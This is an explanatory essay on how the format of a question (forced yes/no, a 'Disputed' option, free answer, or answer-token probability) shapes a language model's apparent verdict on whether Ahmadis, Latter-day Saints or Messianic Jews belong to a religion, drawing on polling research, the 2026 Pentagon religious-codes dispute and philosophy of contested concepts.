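# How question format shapes a language model's answer on who belongs to a religion

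## Disputed religious membership and four ways to ask a model about it

People ask language models whether Ahmadis are Muslim, whether Latter-day Saints are Christian and whether Messianic Jews are Jewish. An answer that places the group inside or outside the religion is a verdict. Believers, governments and scholars disagree about all three groups, so there is no agreed answer to check a model's verdict against. A model's reply also depends partly on what it learned in training and partly on the format of the question. A researcher can ask for a bare yes or no, offer a choice that includes something like "disputed", let the model answer in free prose, or ignore the reply and look up the probability that the model gives to the word "Yes". The same model can look decided in one of these formats and noncommittal in another, which makes it hard to tell whether it had a verdict before it was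 asked.

Paper forms raise the same difficulty, as the US Department of Defense found in June 2026. The department uses religious affiliation codes in its personnel records, and Cunningham's *Pentagon Religious Codes and Christian Identity* (2026) explains that the codes also help it plan how many chaplains of each type it needs. On 5 June it released a memo that cut the list from 211 codes to 31; Religion Clause's *Defense Department's Streamlining of Religious Affiliation Codes Got It into Theological Debate* (2026) gives the dates. Twenty-one of the new codes had the prefix "Christian", as in "Christian – Baptist". The code for the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, whose members are often called Mormons, had no prefix.

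Army Times reported that the Pentagon's spokesman said on the day of release that the shorter list made no claims about the legitimacy of any faith, but Latter-day Saints thought it did. Utah's two senators, both members of the church, protested over the weekend, and on Monday 8 June the Pentagon published a new list without the prefix. CBS News' *Pentagon updates religious codes after criticism from Mormons* quotes a Pentagon statement saying that its job was "not to adjudicate theological debates".

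Some commentators thought the officials who drew up the first list meant to call Latter-day Saints non-Christian. Word&Way's *Latest Pentagon Revision of Religion Affiliation Codes Creates Fresh Problems* gives a good reason to doubt this. Jehovah's Witnesses and Christian Science both received the prefix, although the two denominations to which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has belonged as an adult reject those groups just as firmly. Someone trying to exclude groups they considered non-Christian would have left out all three. This evidence is circumstantial, and records of how officials chose the codes would settle the question better. But the intention hardly matters to how the list worked, because once 21 groups have the prefix, a group without it looks non-Christian.

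Removing the prefix was a way to avoid deciding who is Christian. KUER's *Defense Dept. updates faith traditions list after Mike Lee, John Curtis complaints* (2026) points out that the second list doesn't call the Latter-day Saints Christian either; it only takes the label away from 20 other traditions. The word remains where it is part of a group's name, as in "Orthodox Christian" and "Christian (Non-Denominational)". The law professor Mark Movsesian, in an extract in TaxProf Blog's *Are Latter-day Saints Christians?* (2026), calls this clever and says that it manages the problem without eliminating it. Word&Way noticed something most reporters missed: the revision also dropped the code "Christian – Other". A member of the Disciples of Christ, a mainline Protestant denomination, now has to choose among codes that don't fit, and the church's director of chaplaincy expects such people to end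 up under "Other Religions".

Task & Purpose, a military news site, reported that 22 of the 31 codes were Christian denominations and named the other nine. The Latter-day Saints are not among the nine, so the site must have counted them as Christian, perhaps without noticing, while reporting something else. Models also make such assumptions when they write about a group, and these assumptions may not match their answers to a direct question.

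### The Ahmadis, the Latter-day Saints and the Messianic Jews

The Ahmadiyya movement began in British India in 1889 around Mirza Ghulam Ahmad (1835–1908), according to Pew Research Center's glossary, *Appendix B* (2012). His followers regard him as a reformer of Islam and as the Messiah and Mahdi, the redeemer whom many Muslims expect at the end of time. The dispute is mostly over whether he was also a kind of prophet, as the larger branch of the movement believes. Sunni Muslims hold that Muhammad was the last prophet.

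Both sides appeal to the Quranic phrase that calls Muhammad the "Seal of the Prophets". Most Muslims take it to mean that no prophet comes after him. Ahmadis of the larger branch read it as a statement about perfection, meaning that Muhammad brought the final religious law and that any later prophet must follow that law and bring no new one. An Ahmadi can therefore sincerely affirm that Muhammad is the Seal of the Prophets, and another Muslim can, with equal sincerity, object that the Ahmadi reading leaves the phrase meaningless. The smaller Lahore branch regards Ahmad as a reformer, not a prophet in the full sense.

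In 1974 Pakistan's parliament passed the Second Amendment to the constitution, which defines the Ahmadi community as non-Muslim. A 1984 ordinance barred Ahmadis from publicly practising Islam and from using Islamic terms for their worship. A 1985 revision of the constitutional clause defined "Muslim" and "non-Muslim" separately and named both Ahmadi branches as non-Muslim, including the one that makes the weaker claim about its founder.

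Ahmadis call themselves Muslims and deny that anyone else has the standing to overrule them. Iqbal, an Ahmadi missionary, defends this view in *Are Ahmadis Muslim or Non-Muslim?* He cites a tradition in which Muhammad, taking a census in Medina, told his companions to list everyone who had announced that they were Muslim, without checking their doctrine. In another tradition, anyone who prays as Muslims do, faces the same direction and eats the meat they slaughter is a Muslim. Iqbal concludes that neither a parliament nor a consensus of all Muslims can expel someone who meets these tests. His opponents say the tests are not enough, because a Muslim must also profess the finality of prophethood, and a person who gives up that belief has left Islam, whatever he calls himself. The two sides therefore disagree about whether Ahmadis are Muslims and about what decides the question. A one-word answer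 from a model takes a position on both, but the reader can't tell which sense of "Muslim" it relied on.

The dispute over whether Latter-day Saints are Christian is similar. The church puts Jesus Christ at the centre of its name and worship, and Baptist News Global reported that 97% of Mormons in a January 2012 Pew survey considered their religion Christian. Critics such as Daniel Darling, a Baptist writer whose essay TaxProf Blog excerpts, object on doctrinal grounds. Darling objects that the church treats Father, Son and Holy Ghost as distinct beings, contrary to the historic creeds' doctrine of one God in three persons, and that it gives authority to living prophets. Movsesian suggests that both sides can be right, because Latter-day Saints are surely Christians sociologically, while many churches would hesitate to call them Christians doctrinally and the Catholic Church does not recognise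 their baptism. He adds that the church also sets itself apart from other churches, since it sees itself as the restoration of the original one, which implies that the others lack something.

Messianic Jews believe that Jesus is the Messiah, keep many Jewish observances and describe themselves as Jews. The main Jewish denominations regard their belief as Christian. The word "Jewish" adds a difficulty because it can refer to a people as well as a religion, and a Messianic Jew with Jewish parents may belong to the Jewish people by nearly everyone's definition. Word&Way remarks that Messianic Jews do not fit the Pentagon's Christian codes, its code for Judaism or its code for other religions.

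### What people answer, and how many don't

Pollsters have asked people membership questions, and the results are a useful warning about formats. Pew Research Center's *The World's Muslims* (2012) asked Muslims in five countries whether Ahmadis are Muslims. Pew Research Center's *Romney's Mormon Faith Likely a Factor in Primaries* (2011) asked non-Mormon Americans whether the Mormon religion is Christian. The last column below, calculated from the published figures, shows "yes" answers as a share of all answers that gave a verdict.

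| Question and respondents | Yes | No | No verdict | Yes, among verdicts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmadis Muslim? Bangladesh | 40% | 32% | 28% | 56% |
| Ahmadis Muslim? Thailand (five southern provinces) | 25% | 5% | 70% | 83% |
| Ahmadis Muslim? Malaysia | 16% | 23% | 61% | 41% |
| Ahmadis Muslim? Indonesia | 12% | 78% | 10% | 13% |
| Ahmadis Muslim? Pakistan | 7% | 66% | 26% | 10% |
| Mormonism Christian? United States | 51% | 32% | 17% | 61% |

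For the Ahmadi question, "no verdict" combines people who had never heard of the group with people who didn't know. The American 17% is 100% minus the two published figures.

In Thailand, only a quarter of the Muslims polled accepted Ahmadis, a smaller share than in Bangladesh. If people with no opinion are excluded, however, Thailand becomes by far the most accepting of the five countries, based on the 30% who remain. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things, and a report that gives only one can badly mislead readers. We also can't assume that the other 70% would split five to one if they had to choose, since many of them had probably never thought about it.

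American views on whether Mormonism is Christian barely changed between the election campaigns of 2007 and 2011. *Mormonism Not a Christian Religion* (Heimlich, 2007) reports that 52% said it was and 31% said it was not in 2007. White evangelical Protestants were more likely to reject the label, with 47% saying "not Christian" and 39% saying "Christian" in 2011. Membership disputes also affect large, long-established groups. In Egypt and Morocco, about half of the Muslims Pew polled said that Shias, who form one of Islam's two main branches, are not Muslims.

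The 2011 survey also included an open question, in which respondents gave the one word that best describes the Mormon religion. The most common was "cult", given by 100 respondents, or about 5% of the public. Others said "family", "different" or "polygamy", and some said "Christian". The 51% and 32% from the closed question can't be derived from these words, because most people, given a free choice, mentioned something other than membership. Their answers to the closed question were real, but they were prompted by the question.

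Pakistan is a harsher case. Sahgal (2013), in *In Pakistan, most say Ahmadis are not Muslim*, reports that 7% of Pakistani Muslims in the poll accepted Ahmadis as fellow Muslims and 26% gave no view. A commentary with the same title, on a website of the Lahore branch, argues that this third of the population must have declared Ahmadis non-Muslims elsewhere, because applicants for an identity card or passport have to do so to be counted as Muslims. The commentary comes from a party to the dispute and assumes that everyone in the poll had filled in such a form. Still, a person can have no settled opinion, or even a contrary one, and sign the declaration because the form offers no other way to get a passport as a Muslim.

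### How a model produces an answer

Model replies raise the same doubts because of how a model writes. It works with tokens, which are short pieces of text. A common word such as "Yes" is usually one token, while a rarer word such as "Ahmadis" may take several. Given some text, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into next-token probabilities, which add up to 1. A program then picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating these steps until the reply is complete.

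Picking a token at random in proportion to its probability is called sampling. Most systems let the user adjust it with a number called the temperature. If z(w) is the score of token w and T the temperature, then

P(w) = exp(z(w)/T) / Σ exp(z(v)/T),

where the sum runs over all tokens v in the vocabulary. At T = 1 the program uses the model's probabilities unchanged. A lower temperature exaggerates the differences between them.

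In an invented example, a model has read "Are Ahmadis Muslim?" and has only three candidates for the first word of its reply: "Yes" with probability 0.5, "No" with 0.3, and "The", which would begin a longer explanation, with 0.2. At temperature T = 1, about fifty replies in a hundred begin with "Yes". Halving the temperature squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. The squares are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, which become about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11, so about 66 replies in a hundred now begin with "Yes". Near T = 0, the program practically always picks the most likely token, so nearly all hundred replies begin with "Yes". Someone who saw only the last batch might think the model was certain, although the model is the same at all three temperatures.

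The answer also depends on the kind of model. Developers first train a base model only to predict how a text continues. If its prompt is the bare question about Ahmadis, it may well continue with a second question, as if copying a list from a web page. Developers then train it further on requests paired with good replies, and usually on judgements about which of two replies is better. This produces an instruction-tuned model, the kind used in chat products. The later training teaches the model to answer the question, and in what manner. If raters prefer balance on religious matters, the tuned model becomes more likely to open with "This is a disputed question", even where the base model leaned heavily towards one side. A cautious reply may therefore come from the later training rather than from the absence of a leaning. Many recent models also write out reasoning before the reply, so the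 first word the user sees can depend on several hundred earlier words.

### The four prompts

A prompt is the text that a researcher gives to the model. The simplest format for a membership question is the forced choice, which allows only the listed answers and includes no neutral one:

> Are Ahmadis Muslim? Answer with one word only: Yes or No.

The researcher runs this prompt many times and counts the answers, which gives unambiguous totals. But the model is in roughly the same position as a passport applicant filling in the Pakistani form, because "Yes" and "No" are the only replies that follow the instruction. A "No" may therefore reflect a strong leaning or almost none.

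Adding a neutral option gives the model a permitted way not to choose:

> Are Ahmadis Muslim? Answer with one word only: Yes, No or Disputed.

The wording of that third answer matters. "Disputed" is a true claim about the world, and a person with a strong opinion could still pick it. "Prefer not to answer" is not a claim about the world, and "Don't know" is an admission of ignorance. Pew's third category is closest to "Don't know".

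In the free-answer format the researcher asks the question and adds nothing:

> Are Ahmadis Muslim?

The model may now give a verdict, explain who affirms the membership and who denies it, or do both. Someone has to read and sort the replies, which requires judgement calls that the other formats avoid, such as whether "Ahmadis are Muslims, though many Muslims disagree" counts as a "yes" or as a report of disagreement.

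For the answer-token probability, the researcher stops the prompt just where the answer should come:

> Question: Are Ahmadis Muslim? Answer Yes or No.
> Answer:

The researcher reads the probabilities that the model gives "Yes" and "No" as the next token, without generating a reply, and converts them into a score by one of several rules. A single run gives a graded score, whereas sampling would need hundreds of replies, but the method works only if the company behind the model lets outsiders see the probabilities. In the invented example above, the probabilities would be 0.5 for "Yes" and 0.3 for "No", with the remaining 0.2 on other tokens.

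Refusals matter in all four formats. A refusal is a reply that declines to answer, such as "I'm not able to take a position on that". A careful tally counts it separately from a report of disagreement, which sets out who holds what and leaves the choice open. Models can also refuse a forced choice by ignoring the instruction. Measuring answer-token probability produces no reply, so a researcher has to let the model finish some replies to the same prompt and count how many decline. Leaving refusals out creates the same problem as in the Thai figures. If, again with invented numbers, a hundred forced-choice runs produce 30 "Yes", 10 "No" and 60 refusals, "Yes" makes up 75% of the verdicts but only 30% of the replies.

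No published study seems to have put the same membership question to the same models in all four formats. Most of the relevant experiments concern political opinions, social bias, moral values or Islamic law, so applying their results to Ahmadis or Latter-day Saints requires an argument that they carry over. That argument is fairly strong when the answer list itself causes the effect, because a model that has to write "Yes" or "No" cannot report a disagreement, whether the subject is taxation or prophethood. The argument is weaker for the size of an effect, which depends on what the training text contains about a particular group and on how developers have trained the model to handle religion. Unlike most political questions, membership questions concern a group that has its own answer, and whether that answer should count is part of the dispute. A model tuned to respect how people describe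 themselves could for that reason alone say "Yes" to all three questions at the head of this section, whatever position it would give on prophecy, the Trinity or the Messiah.

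## What it would mean for a model to hold a latent verdict

A latent verdict is a stable disposition towards one answer that exists before anyone asks the question and shows in more than one format. A model that says "Yes" every time someone asks whether Ahmadis are Muslim may have such a disposition. It may also be following an instruction to answer in one word, and choosing "Yes" for reasons that have little to do with Ahmadis.

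"Disposition" has its ordinary meaning here. A glass on a shelf is fragile because it would break if dropped. A model can likewise have a latent verdict before a conversation begins, even if it stores nothing like the sentence "Ahmadis are Muslims" and has not worked out the answer in advance. Most people who can multiply have never thought about 17 × 24, but they are still disposed to answer 408. The definition leaves open whether a model believes anything in the way a person does.

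Knowledge of who holds which view is easy to mistake for a latent verdict. A model can report that Ahmadis call themselves Muslims and that Pakistan's constitution defines them as non-Muslims, but an encyclopedia can report the same without taking a side. People also often have opinions about issues they know little about. *Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981), a review of survey research, describes a 1956 study of adults in Champaign-Urbana, Illinois. Depending on the question, 14% to 47% of those who couldn't define a term in it still gave an opinion, as did 62% to 83% of those who didn't know a basic fact about the issue. A model's accurate summary of the Ahmadi dispute is therefore poor evidence of whether it holds a verdict.

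A model's working default, the membership it assumes when it writes about a group, is better evidence because nobody has asked for a verdict. If a model includes an Ahmadi in a list of Muslim scientists, it has treated Ahmadis as Muslims. But the same model might treat them as non-Muslims when drafting a memo on Pakistani passport rules, and might decline to choose when asked directly. A default is evidence of a latent verdict only if it holds across tasks and matches the answer the model gives when asked.

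A forced answer is weaker evidence of a latent verdict than an unforced one. At a low temperature, even a model that is almost evenly split between the options can give the same forced answer every time, so a latent verdict is only one possible explanation for that consistency.

Finally, researchers can look for a latent verdict inside the model. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict something from them. Suppose a probe separates groups that the model's training text usually describes as Muslim from groups that it doesn't. The probe may have detected a verdict or just how often the word "Muslim" appears near a group's name. Even if the probe is very accurate, the model may not use the pattern when it answers. Before treating the pattern as the source of a latent verdict, a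 researcher would have to alter the activations and check, in several question formats, whether the model's answers change.

### Four senses of "Muslim"

A verdict also needs a subject, and the word "Muslim" can mean several things.

| Sense | What settles the question | Are Ahmadis Muslim? |
|---|---|---|
| Self-identification | What the members call themselves | Yes |
| Doctrine | Whether their beliefs meet a tradition's conditions | No, on the usual reading of the finality of prophethood; yes, on the Ahmadi reading |
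| Law | The constitution or statutes of a particular country | No, in Pakistan |
| Scholarly classification | The scheme a researcher uses | Yes, if the scheme groups movements by historical descent and shared scripture; other schemes may differ |

The "yes" in the first row and the "no" in the third do not contradict each other because they answer different questions. Ahmadis call themselves Muslims, but Pakistani law does not count them as Muslims. The legal answer changed in 1974 without any change in what Ahmadis believed or called themselves. Law can also differ from doctrine. Pakistan's constitution excludes the Lahore branch too, although a critic who objects only to belief in a prophet after Muhammad has less reason to exclude it.

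A model could answer "Yes" in one conversation and "No" in another and still be consistent, if the surrounding text suggested a different sense of the question each time. A researcher who saw only the two answers would record the model as unstable.

Separating the senses of "Muslim" is less neutral than it looks, though. The census tradition that Iqbal, the Ahmadi missionary, cites makes self-identification a religious test of who is a Muslim, so the reply "They identify as Muslims, but doctrinally they are not" contradicts the Ahmadi position.

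### Why the argument continues after the senses are clear

A table like the one above would end the dispute if the two sides were merely talking past each other. *Essentially Contested Concepts* (Gallie, 1956) explains why some disputes continue even with such a table. Gallie imagines a championship in a game like skittles, with no points or judges, where the champions are whichever team plays best. One team bowls for speed, another for direction, and another for spin, and each team's supporters call it the champions. At any moment one team has the largest and loudest following, but the other teams' supporters don't concede.

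Gallie gives seven conditions for a concept of this kind:

1. The word credits someone with a valued achievement.
2. The achievement has several parts.
3. People can rank the importance of those parts differently without absurdity.
4. The achievement can take new forms as circumstances change, and nobody can prescribe them in advance.
5. Each party knows that others contest its use of the word and has some appreciation of their criteria.
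6. All parties accept the authority of the same original example.
7. It is plausible that their competition sustains or develops what the original achieved.

The first five conditions define the concept. Gallie adds two more, the shared example and the benefit of competition, to rule out confusion, in which people use one word for two separate things and need only notice that they do. He discusses art, democracy, social justice and adherence to a religion, and thinks that religion, which he illustrates with the phrase "a Christian life", comes closest to meeting all seven. He has some doubt about the fifth condition, since Christianity might in principle have developed without rival uses of its key terms, but he thinks that its history has by now made the rivalry part of it.

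The Ahmadi dispute meets the condition of a shared example about as well as any dispute could, because both sides appeal to Muhammad and the Quran. They also rank the parts differently. Iqbal puts profession and practice first, while his opponents put the finality of prophethood first. The requirement that the word express praise fits less well, because "Muslim" may be praise in a sermon but is just a category in a census. Gallie's examples also concern doing something well, which comes in degrees. Two teams can dispute the championship while both plainly play the game, whereas a membership dispute is about whether one of them is playing at all. Gallie thinks competition has benefits but concedes that the harm can be too great, for instance if "savage political cleavages" form between the supporters. A constitutional amendment that names the losing side comes close to that.

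Where Gallie's account does fit, both sides may have respectable arguments, but argument cannot settle the dispute. A model with a latent verdict has then taken a side, and nobody can mark its answer right or wrong as they could an answer about the boiling point of water. Under Gallie's fifth condition, a competent speaker knows that others contest the word, so a model that reports the disagreement may still have a verdict of its own.

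In psychology, Joshua Knobe, Sandeep Prasada and George Newman proposed in 2013 that some single words express "dual character concepts". Phillips and Plunkett (2023) describe such a concept as connecting a set of descriptive features with an abstract value, and people can use either to decide what falls under it. Someone who has a laboratory job but ignores inconvenient evidence is a scientist by the descriptive features, but we might say he is not a true scientist. An experiment in *Dual Character Concepts in Social Cognition* (2017) suggests that, for social roles such as artist and scientist, the value represents a commitment to the role's idealised basic function.

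If "Muslim" works in the same way, one speaker can accept both "Ahmadis are Muslims" and "Ahmadis are not true Muslims." Adding "true" to a prompt would then be risky, since it could change the criterion while seeming only to add emphasis. This idea would fit a critic who grants that Ahmadis are Muslims in the descriptive sense but finds them lacking in commitment. It doesn't fit the main Ahmadi dispute very well, because the usual critic treats belief in the finality of prophethood as a requirement for being a Muslim at all, however devout the Ahmadi may be.

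Psychologists and philosophers also disagree about whether these concepts exist as a separate class. Phillips and Plunkett ran three studies and concluded that general features of language use probably explain the evidence better. Keiser, in *Dual Character Concept Terms*, argues that the words have two related meanings, and points out that French and Spanish mark the difference. On all these accounts, two membership questions that both contain "Muslim" may differ in meaning.

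Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, explain how people can disagree even when they mean different things by the same word. In one of their examples, two speakers on sports radio debate whether the racehorse Secretariat was an athlete. Both know how fast the horse was and which races he won. One applies "athlete" to animals and the other never does, so each may be saying something true in his own sense of the word. They still disagree, because each speaker, by using the word his own way, is pressing the other to do the same. Plunkett and Sundell call this a metalinguistic negotiation, meaning a usually unspoken dispute over how best to use a word in a given context.

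Their example of torture is closer to the dispute in Pakistan. One speaker uses the United Nations definition, which includes severe physical or mental suffering inflicted to obtain information or to punish. The other uses a former US Justice Department definition, which required pain as severe as that accompanying death, organ failure or permanent impairment of a significant body function. "Waterboarding is torture" can be true on one definition and false on the other, but the speakers still disagree about which definition should govern the treatment of prisoners. Similarly, a Pakistani legislator and an Ahmadi missionary can agree on what Ahmadis believe about their founder and still disagree about which definition of "Muslim" should govern worship and passports.

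This account also faces objections. *Spicy, tall, and metalinguistic negotiations* argues that people can convey claims about usage in this way only if they know that they mean different things, and that it is implausible that competent speakers are so unaware of what they are communicating. This objection only partly applies to the Ahmadi case, because both sides know each other's definitions. But many of them would say that they are arguing about what God revealed, and that the word is secondary. Plunkett and Sundell reply that ordinary speakers can be wrong about how their own language works. Marques goes further in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, arguing that such negotiations are neither necessary nor sufficient for genuine disputes about values. Her objection seems right for at least part of the Ahmadi case, because the two sides would still disagree about whether a prophet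 can come after Muhammad even if they both gave up the word "Muslim".

Where the dispute is about what the word means, a model's latent verdict may be the definition it uses by default, when the prompt doesn't supply one. If so, we should expect its answer to change when we tell it to "Use the definition in Pakistan's constitution". The model would still have its verdict, because following that instruction doesn't change its default.

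### From a forced answer to a latent verdict

Researchers who treat a yes-or-no answer as a model's real view need an argument with three premises:

1. The model has a stable disposition towards one verdict before the question.
2. The forced-choice format neither creates nor changes that disposition.
3. "Yes" or "No" can express it.

#### Does a stable disposition exist?

The best reason to doubt this comes from research on people. Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, used a survey in which the same Americans answered political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Smith reports that each person's answers only weakly predicted their answers two years later, with correlations of about 0.3 to 0.5. Changes of mind seem an unlikely explanation, because the overall totals barely moved, so conversions in each direction would have had to cancel out almost exactly. Answers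 four years apart were also typically as closely related as answers two years apart, whereas drifting opinions should have weakened the correlation over the longer gap.

Converse proposed that some people had real opinions that never changed, while the rest had none and picked an answer at random each time. In an invented example, 400 of 1,000 respondents have fixed opinions, evenly divided, and the other 600 toss a coin. Between the first two interviews, about 300 of the coin-tossers change their answer. The other 300 repeat theirs by chance, so they look the same as the people with opinions. The overall split stays at 50–50, and the correlation between the two interviews is 0.4, within the range that Converse found.

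The model also predicts how people will answer in the third interview. Those who changed sides between the first two should answer at random. Those who kept the same side should show a moderate correlation, because the group includes both people with real opinions and people who repeated their answer by chance. This prediction fitted the data almost perfectly on a question about power and housing, and came close on the other questions. In the most extreme case, the data seemed to imply that up to 80% of people had no real position, and Converse called their answers non-attitudes.

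George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked Americans whether the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which never existed, should be repealed. According to University of Cincinnati's *Vanity Fair* (2019), a third of respondents gave a firm opinion. HuffPost reports a range of 20% to 40% across a series of surveys on fictitious or little-known legislation. When the researchers offered the reply "haven't thought much about this issue" in one experiment, the share with an opinion fell from 24% to 4%. Sturgis and Smith (2010), in *Fictitious Issues Revisited*, found that a significant minority of the British public would also evaluate policy issues that didn't exist.

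If people give opinions about a law that doesn't exist, a language model that has to answer "Yes" or "No" can surely do the same for a religious group that doesn't exist. A researcher could test this by inventing a religious movement with a plausible name and asking the model whether its members are Muslim. If the model answers "Yes" as readily as it does for Ahmadis, its answer about Ahmadis is weak evidence that it holds a verdict on them.

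Defenders of stable dispositions have two decent replies. The first comes from later researchers who reanalysed Converse's data and blamed the questions. Smith cites Christopher Achen, who concluded that measurement error came mainly from the survey instruments, and John Pierce and Douglas Rose, who argued that responses vary around stable underlying attitudes. Smith himself thinks that both camps separate attitudes from non-attitudes too sharply, and that the two lie on a continuum. The second reply is that Ahmadis, unlike the Public Affairs Act, are real. A model has presumably been trained on a good deal of text about them, so it has material for a disposition that nobody could have about the Act.

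These replies show that a disposition is possible, but a researcher still has to find it. Converse's natural test was to repeat the same question. That is much less useful with a model, because any variation in its answers to an identical prompt comes from sampling. The more important test is to change the prompt and see whether the model still leans the same way.

#### Does the format leave the disposition alone?

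In *Opinions on Fictitious Issues*, Bishop, Tuchfarber and Oldendick (1986) used split-ballot experiments, which give different versions of a question to different respondents. They concluded that people offer opinions on fictitious issues largely because of pressure to answer, which comes from the wording of the questions and the handling of "don't know" replies. Real topics show a similar pattern. On a 1978 scale of conservatism and liberalism that Smith cites, the share of respondents who said they didn't know was 4.7% when the question didn't mention that option and 22.4% when it did.

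A question's wording can lead people to a particular opinion as well as pressure them to have one. HuffPost and the polling firm YouGov later asked about the fictitious act online, with "unsure" as a listed answer. When told that "some people" wanted to repeal it, 15% of respondents took a side. When told that President Obama wanted to repeal it, 39% of Republicans disagreed, compared with 3% of Democrats. When told that Republicans in Congress wanted to repeal it, 28% of Democrats disagreed, compared with 4% of Republicans. These answers were far from random, since they followed from partisan loyalties people already had, but those loyalties weren't opinions about the act.

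A model is, if anything, more exposed to this problem, because the instruction to answer yes or no is part of the text from which it computes the answer. Mentioning Ahmadi "mosques" in the prompt may make "Yes" more likely, while mentioning Pakistan's constitution may make "No" more likely. A model that reasons before it replies may also form a verdict while reasoning and then report it.

The best reply is that triggering a disposition doesn't create it. The model's parameters, the numbers fixed in training, stay the same whichever prompt a researcher uses. Even a verdict that the model works out on the spot may be one it would reach every time, just as a person works out 408. When the calculation happens doesn't matter much, as long as the result is reliable. This seems correct, but it means that the forced answer alone is no longer enough to reveal a verdict, as the argument needed it to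 be. The researcher has to use other prompts to learn whether the model reaches the same verdict under them.

#### Can "Yes" or "No" express it?

Suppose a model is disposed to count Ahmadis as Muslims when the subject is their own identity, as non-Muslims when it is Pakistani law, and as a disputed case when it is doctrine. Neither "Yes" nor "No" expresses that disposition. Survey researchers face the same problem with human respondents. Smith mentions Leo Bogart's observation that complex attitudes may not fit the categories offered.

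A defender can answer that people use the word "Muslim" every day without first choosing among four senses. When hospital kitchen staff ask whether a patient is Muslim, everyone understands that they want to know what to serve. Words have default senses in ordinary language, and a forced choice may reveal which one a model uses. That is a fair reply, but a "Yes" would then show only which sense the model defaults to, and a reader couldn't infer from it that the model sides with Ahmadis on prophethood.

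Specifying the sense of "Muslim" in the question is of limited help. "Does Pakistan's constitution define Ahmadis as Muslims?" suits a yes-or-no answer, but it only tests knowledge of the constitution, so an Ahmadi and his fiercest critic would both say "No". "Are Ahmadis Muslims according to the correct understanding of Islam?" keeps the dispute, but the answer depends on whose understanding the model treats as correct, and one word won't show how it made that choice.

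### Four tests

Since a forced answer can't establish a latent verdict by itself, a researcher needs evidence that a format artifact would be unlikely to produce.

A verdict is stable under rewording if it stays the same when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. A researcher could test this by asking "Do Ahmadis count as Muslims?", listing "No" before "Yes", or calling the group "the Ahmadiyya community". It is hard to choose rewordings that keep the meaning the same. "Are Ahmadis true Muslims?" may introduce a different criterion, and "Does Islam include Ahmadis?" may put more emphasis on classification. A change of verdict on those prompts would therefore be weaker evidence of instability than a change caused by the order of the answers, which would be strong evidence because no theory of religious membership depends on which answer is listed first.

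A test of consistency under negation checks whether a model's answer reverses when the question is negated. Let p be the share of "Yes" answers to "Are Ahmadis Muslims?" and q the share of "Yes" answers to "Are Ahmadis non-Muslims?", assuming no refusals. A consistent model should have p + q close to 1. With invented numbers, p = 0.9 and q = 0.1 would pass, while p = 0.9 and q = 0.8 would suggest a tendency to say "Yes" to either question. A model that chooses between "Yes" and "No" with equal probability would also have p + q = 1, so p must also be well away from 0.5 to indicate a latent verdict.

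Agreement across formats requires the model to give the same verdict when asked in more than one way, and some agreements are stronger evidence of a latent verdict than others. A forced "Yes" and a high probability for the word "Yes" may agree only because both come from the same prompt. The evidence is better if the model gives a forced "Yes" and also says in a free answer, unprompted, that Ahmadis are Muslims, since it could have avoided saying so. Picking "Disputed" when that option is available neither contradicts nor confirms a forced "Yes". A model that answers "Yes" only when forced to choose does not meet the requirement.

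One test of a latent verdict is whether it predicts what the model does when membership isn't the question. A researcher could describe an invented town with 900 Sunni and 100 Ahmadi residents, and ask the model to write a short profile that includes the size of the Muslim population. A model with a latent verdict that Ahmadis are Muslims should tend to write 1,000, and one with the opposite verdict should tend to write 900. The task must not supply a legal or doctrinal standard, because the model may simply follow it.

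The researcher should also check whether a simpler rule would give the same prediction. A model that always accepts people's descriptions of themselves would also write 1,000. If it did so reliably in every format, it would have a latent verdict by the definition above, but that verdict would come from a rule about self-description, not a view of prophethood.

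## Yes/no answers under instruction to commit

Researchers who want a model's position on a disputed matter often start by requiring a yes or no, because such answers are easy to collect and count. Users outside research make similar demands, as when someone reads three balanced paragraphs about the Ahmadis and types "just tell me, yes or no".

### How researchers force an answer

Researchers get a model to commit mainly by telling it to reply with a listed answer and nothing else. Many have it write "A" or "B" instead of "Yes" or "No". They can also cap the length of the reply. For *IslamicMMLU*, a test of knowledge about Islam, Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues (2026) asked for a single letter and cut the model off after ten tokens, which leaves almost no room for a qualification.

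The parser, the program that turns each reply into a recorded answer, can also force an answer after the model has replied. A strict parser discards any reply that doesn't begin with a listed answer, while a loose parser accepts a listed answer anywhere in the text. Given the reply "I can't reduce this to Yes or No", a loose parser could record "Yes" even though the model declined to choose.

A parser can record an answer of A or B even when the model did not clearly choose one. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (Won, Jang and Kim, 2026) asked nine models to choose between options A and B in 18 dilemmas, such as fairness against loyalty. On one dilemma, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined or hedged in 26 of about 40 replies, for example with "I cannot reduce this choice to A or B", but the parser still took a letter from these replies. This made Haiku appear to favour the same letter whichever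 option it stood for. The researchers could correct the mistake only because they had kept the full text of the replies.

Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, used a less restrictive method. They gave models everyday dilemmas written as a user asking for advice, such as whether a manager should admit to being afraid of layoffs. The model had to recommend exactly one of two actions in at most two sentences, but it could choose its own words. A judge model then matched each reply to one of the actions or to neither. This format still requires the model to commit, but its answer doesn't depend on a single word or letter.

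### Reasons to force

In early trials, Taubenfeld and colleagues found both limits essential. Without them, models often produced long lists of considerations, and most frequently replied that either action was possible. Reading such replies by hand, the researchers found that a noncommittal model often had an inclination that a user could bring out by pressing. They regard their prompt as a stand-in for a user who insists on a clear recommendation.

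They then collected 20 replies to each of about 2,300 dilemmas from 25 models, at temperature 1. The judge model couldn't identify the chosen action in 4% of replies, despite the instruction to commit. That loss is tolerable with 20 samples, since 99% of the dilemmas still had at least ten usable replies. The forced choices were also very consistent. Even on dilemmas that divided human raters about evenly, an average of more than 91% of a model's replies to the same dilemma recommended the same action.

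This is encouraging for anyone looking for latent verdicts, because models that would have hedged did not answer at random when forced to choose. But all 20 replies answered the same prompt, so its wording or the order of its options could have produced the agreement. In the same study, all 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of a scale of impulsiveness, but most of them recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. A model's answer to "Are Ahmadis Muslim?" could be an equally poor guide to whether it counts Ahmadis as Muslims in a task.

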